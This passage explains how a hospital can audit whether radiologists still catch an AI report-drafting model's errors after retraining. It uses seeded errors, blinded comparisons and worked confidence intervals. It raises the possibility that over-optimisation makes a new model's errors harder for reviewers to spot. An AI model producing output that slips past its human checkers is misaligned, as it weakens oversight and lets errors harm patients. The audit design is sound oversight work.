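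Confirmed outcomes don't depend on whether an expert found the report convincing. A biopsy, for example, can show whether a nodule was cancer. But the result may take months, and only patients whose doctors ordered a biopsy will have one. If a report wrongly describes a growing nodule as stable, the patient may not have a biopsy, and comparing reports with biopsy results would then miss the error. Later scans and cancer registries would reveal some of these cases. A biopsy also tests only the report's conclusion and can't show whether the nodule was visible on the earlier film.

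The hospital should also compare the new model with the old one on fresh cases, without telling the radiologists which model wrote each report. The radiologists should count serious errors, not just say which report they prefer. If the new reports are noticeably longer, the radiologists may guess which is which, so the hospital should ask them afterwards whether they could tell.

None of these checks measures whether signatories still catch the model's mistakes. For that, the hospital can plant errors of its own.

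### A seeded-error audit

Before retraining, the hospital plants one serious error in each of 100 sound drafts by the current model, such as a wrong side or a false statement about an earlier film. After retraining, it plants 100 errors of the same kinds in the new model's drafts. Each time, it mixes the faulty drafts with sound ones so that reviewers can't assume every draft contains an error. The sound drafts also show how often reviewers "correct" something that was right.

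The audit is safest in a separate queue of old cases, but reviewers may read more carefully if they know it is a test. Planting errors in live reports is more realistic, but staff must agree in advance that audits will happen, and the system must reliably block anyone from filing or acting on a report until the correct text is restored.

Suppose reviewers catch 80 of the 100 errors before retraining and 65 of the 100 after it. The calculation is

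fall in the catch rate = 0.80 − 0.65 = 0.15

standard error = √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 100 + 0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.062

95% interval = 0.15 ± 1.96 × 0.062, or about 0.03 to 0.27

The catch rate has fallen by 15 points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 27 points. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its true size could be trivial or very large. With 400 errors in each round and the same catch rates, the interval would narrow to about 9 to 21 points. The formula assumes that the results are independent, so the real uncertainty is greater if, for example, five reviewers read 20 faulty drafts each and one of them was exhausted that week.

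The audit doesn't show why the rate fell. To find out, the hospital can plant new errors in the old model's drafts and have the same reviewers check those drafts now. If they catch only about 65% of these errors too, the reviewers have probably become less vigilant, perhaps because they have seen few mistakes recently. If they still catch about 80%, something about the new drafts makes errors harder to notice, which over-optimisation could cause.

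A lower catch rate doesn't always make the service less safe, because the new model may make fewer errors in the first place. The number that matters to patients is

errors in signed reports = errors in drafts × share that reviewers miss

The error counts in this table are invented, and the calculation assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
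| Serious errors per 1,000 drafts | 100 | 70 |
| Share that reviewers miss | 20% | 35% |
| Serious errors per 1,000 signed reports | 20 | 24.5 |

The new model makes 30% fewer errors, but more errors reach signed reports. It would have to make at most about 57 errors per 1,000 drafts to keep patients from being worse off. However, the audit can't settle whether more errors are getting through. If the old catch rate was 80%, the interval for the share of errors that reviewers now miss is 23% to 47%, or 16 to 33 errors per 1,000 signed reports.

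A cautious hospital would keep the old model in service while it ran a larger audit, and would decide beforehand how large a drop would rule out the new one. It would also stop using approvals as training labels during the audit, because at the new catch rate, about 24 of every 1,000 drafts would enter the next round of training as expert-approved text containing a serious error.
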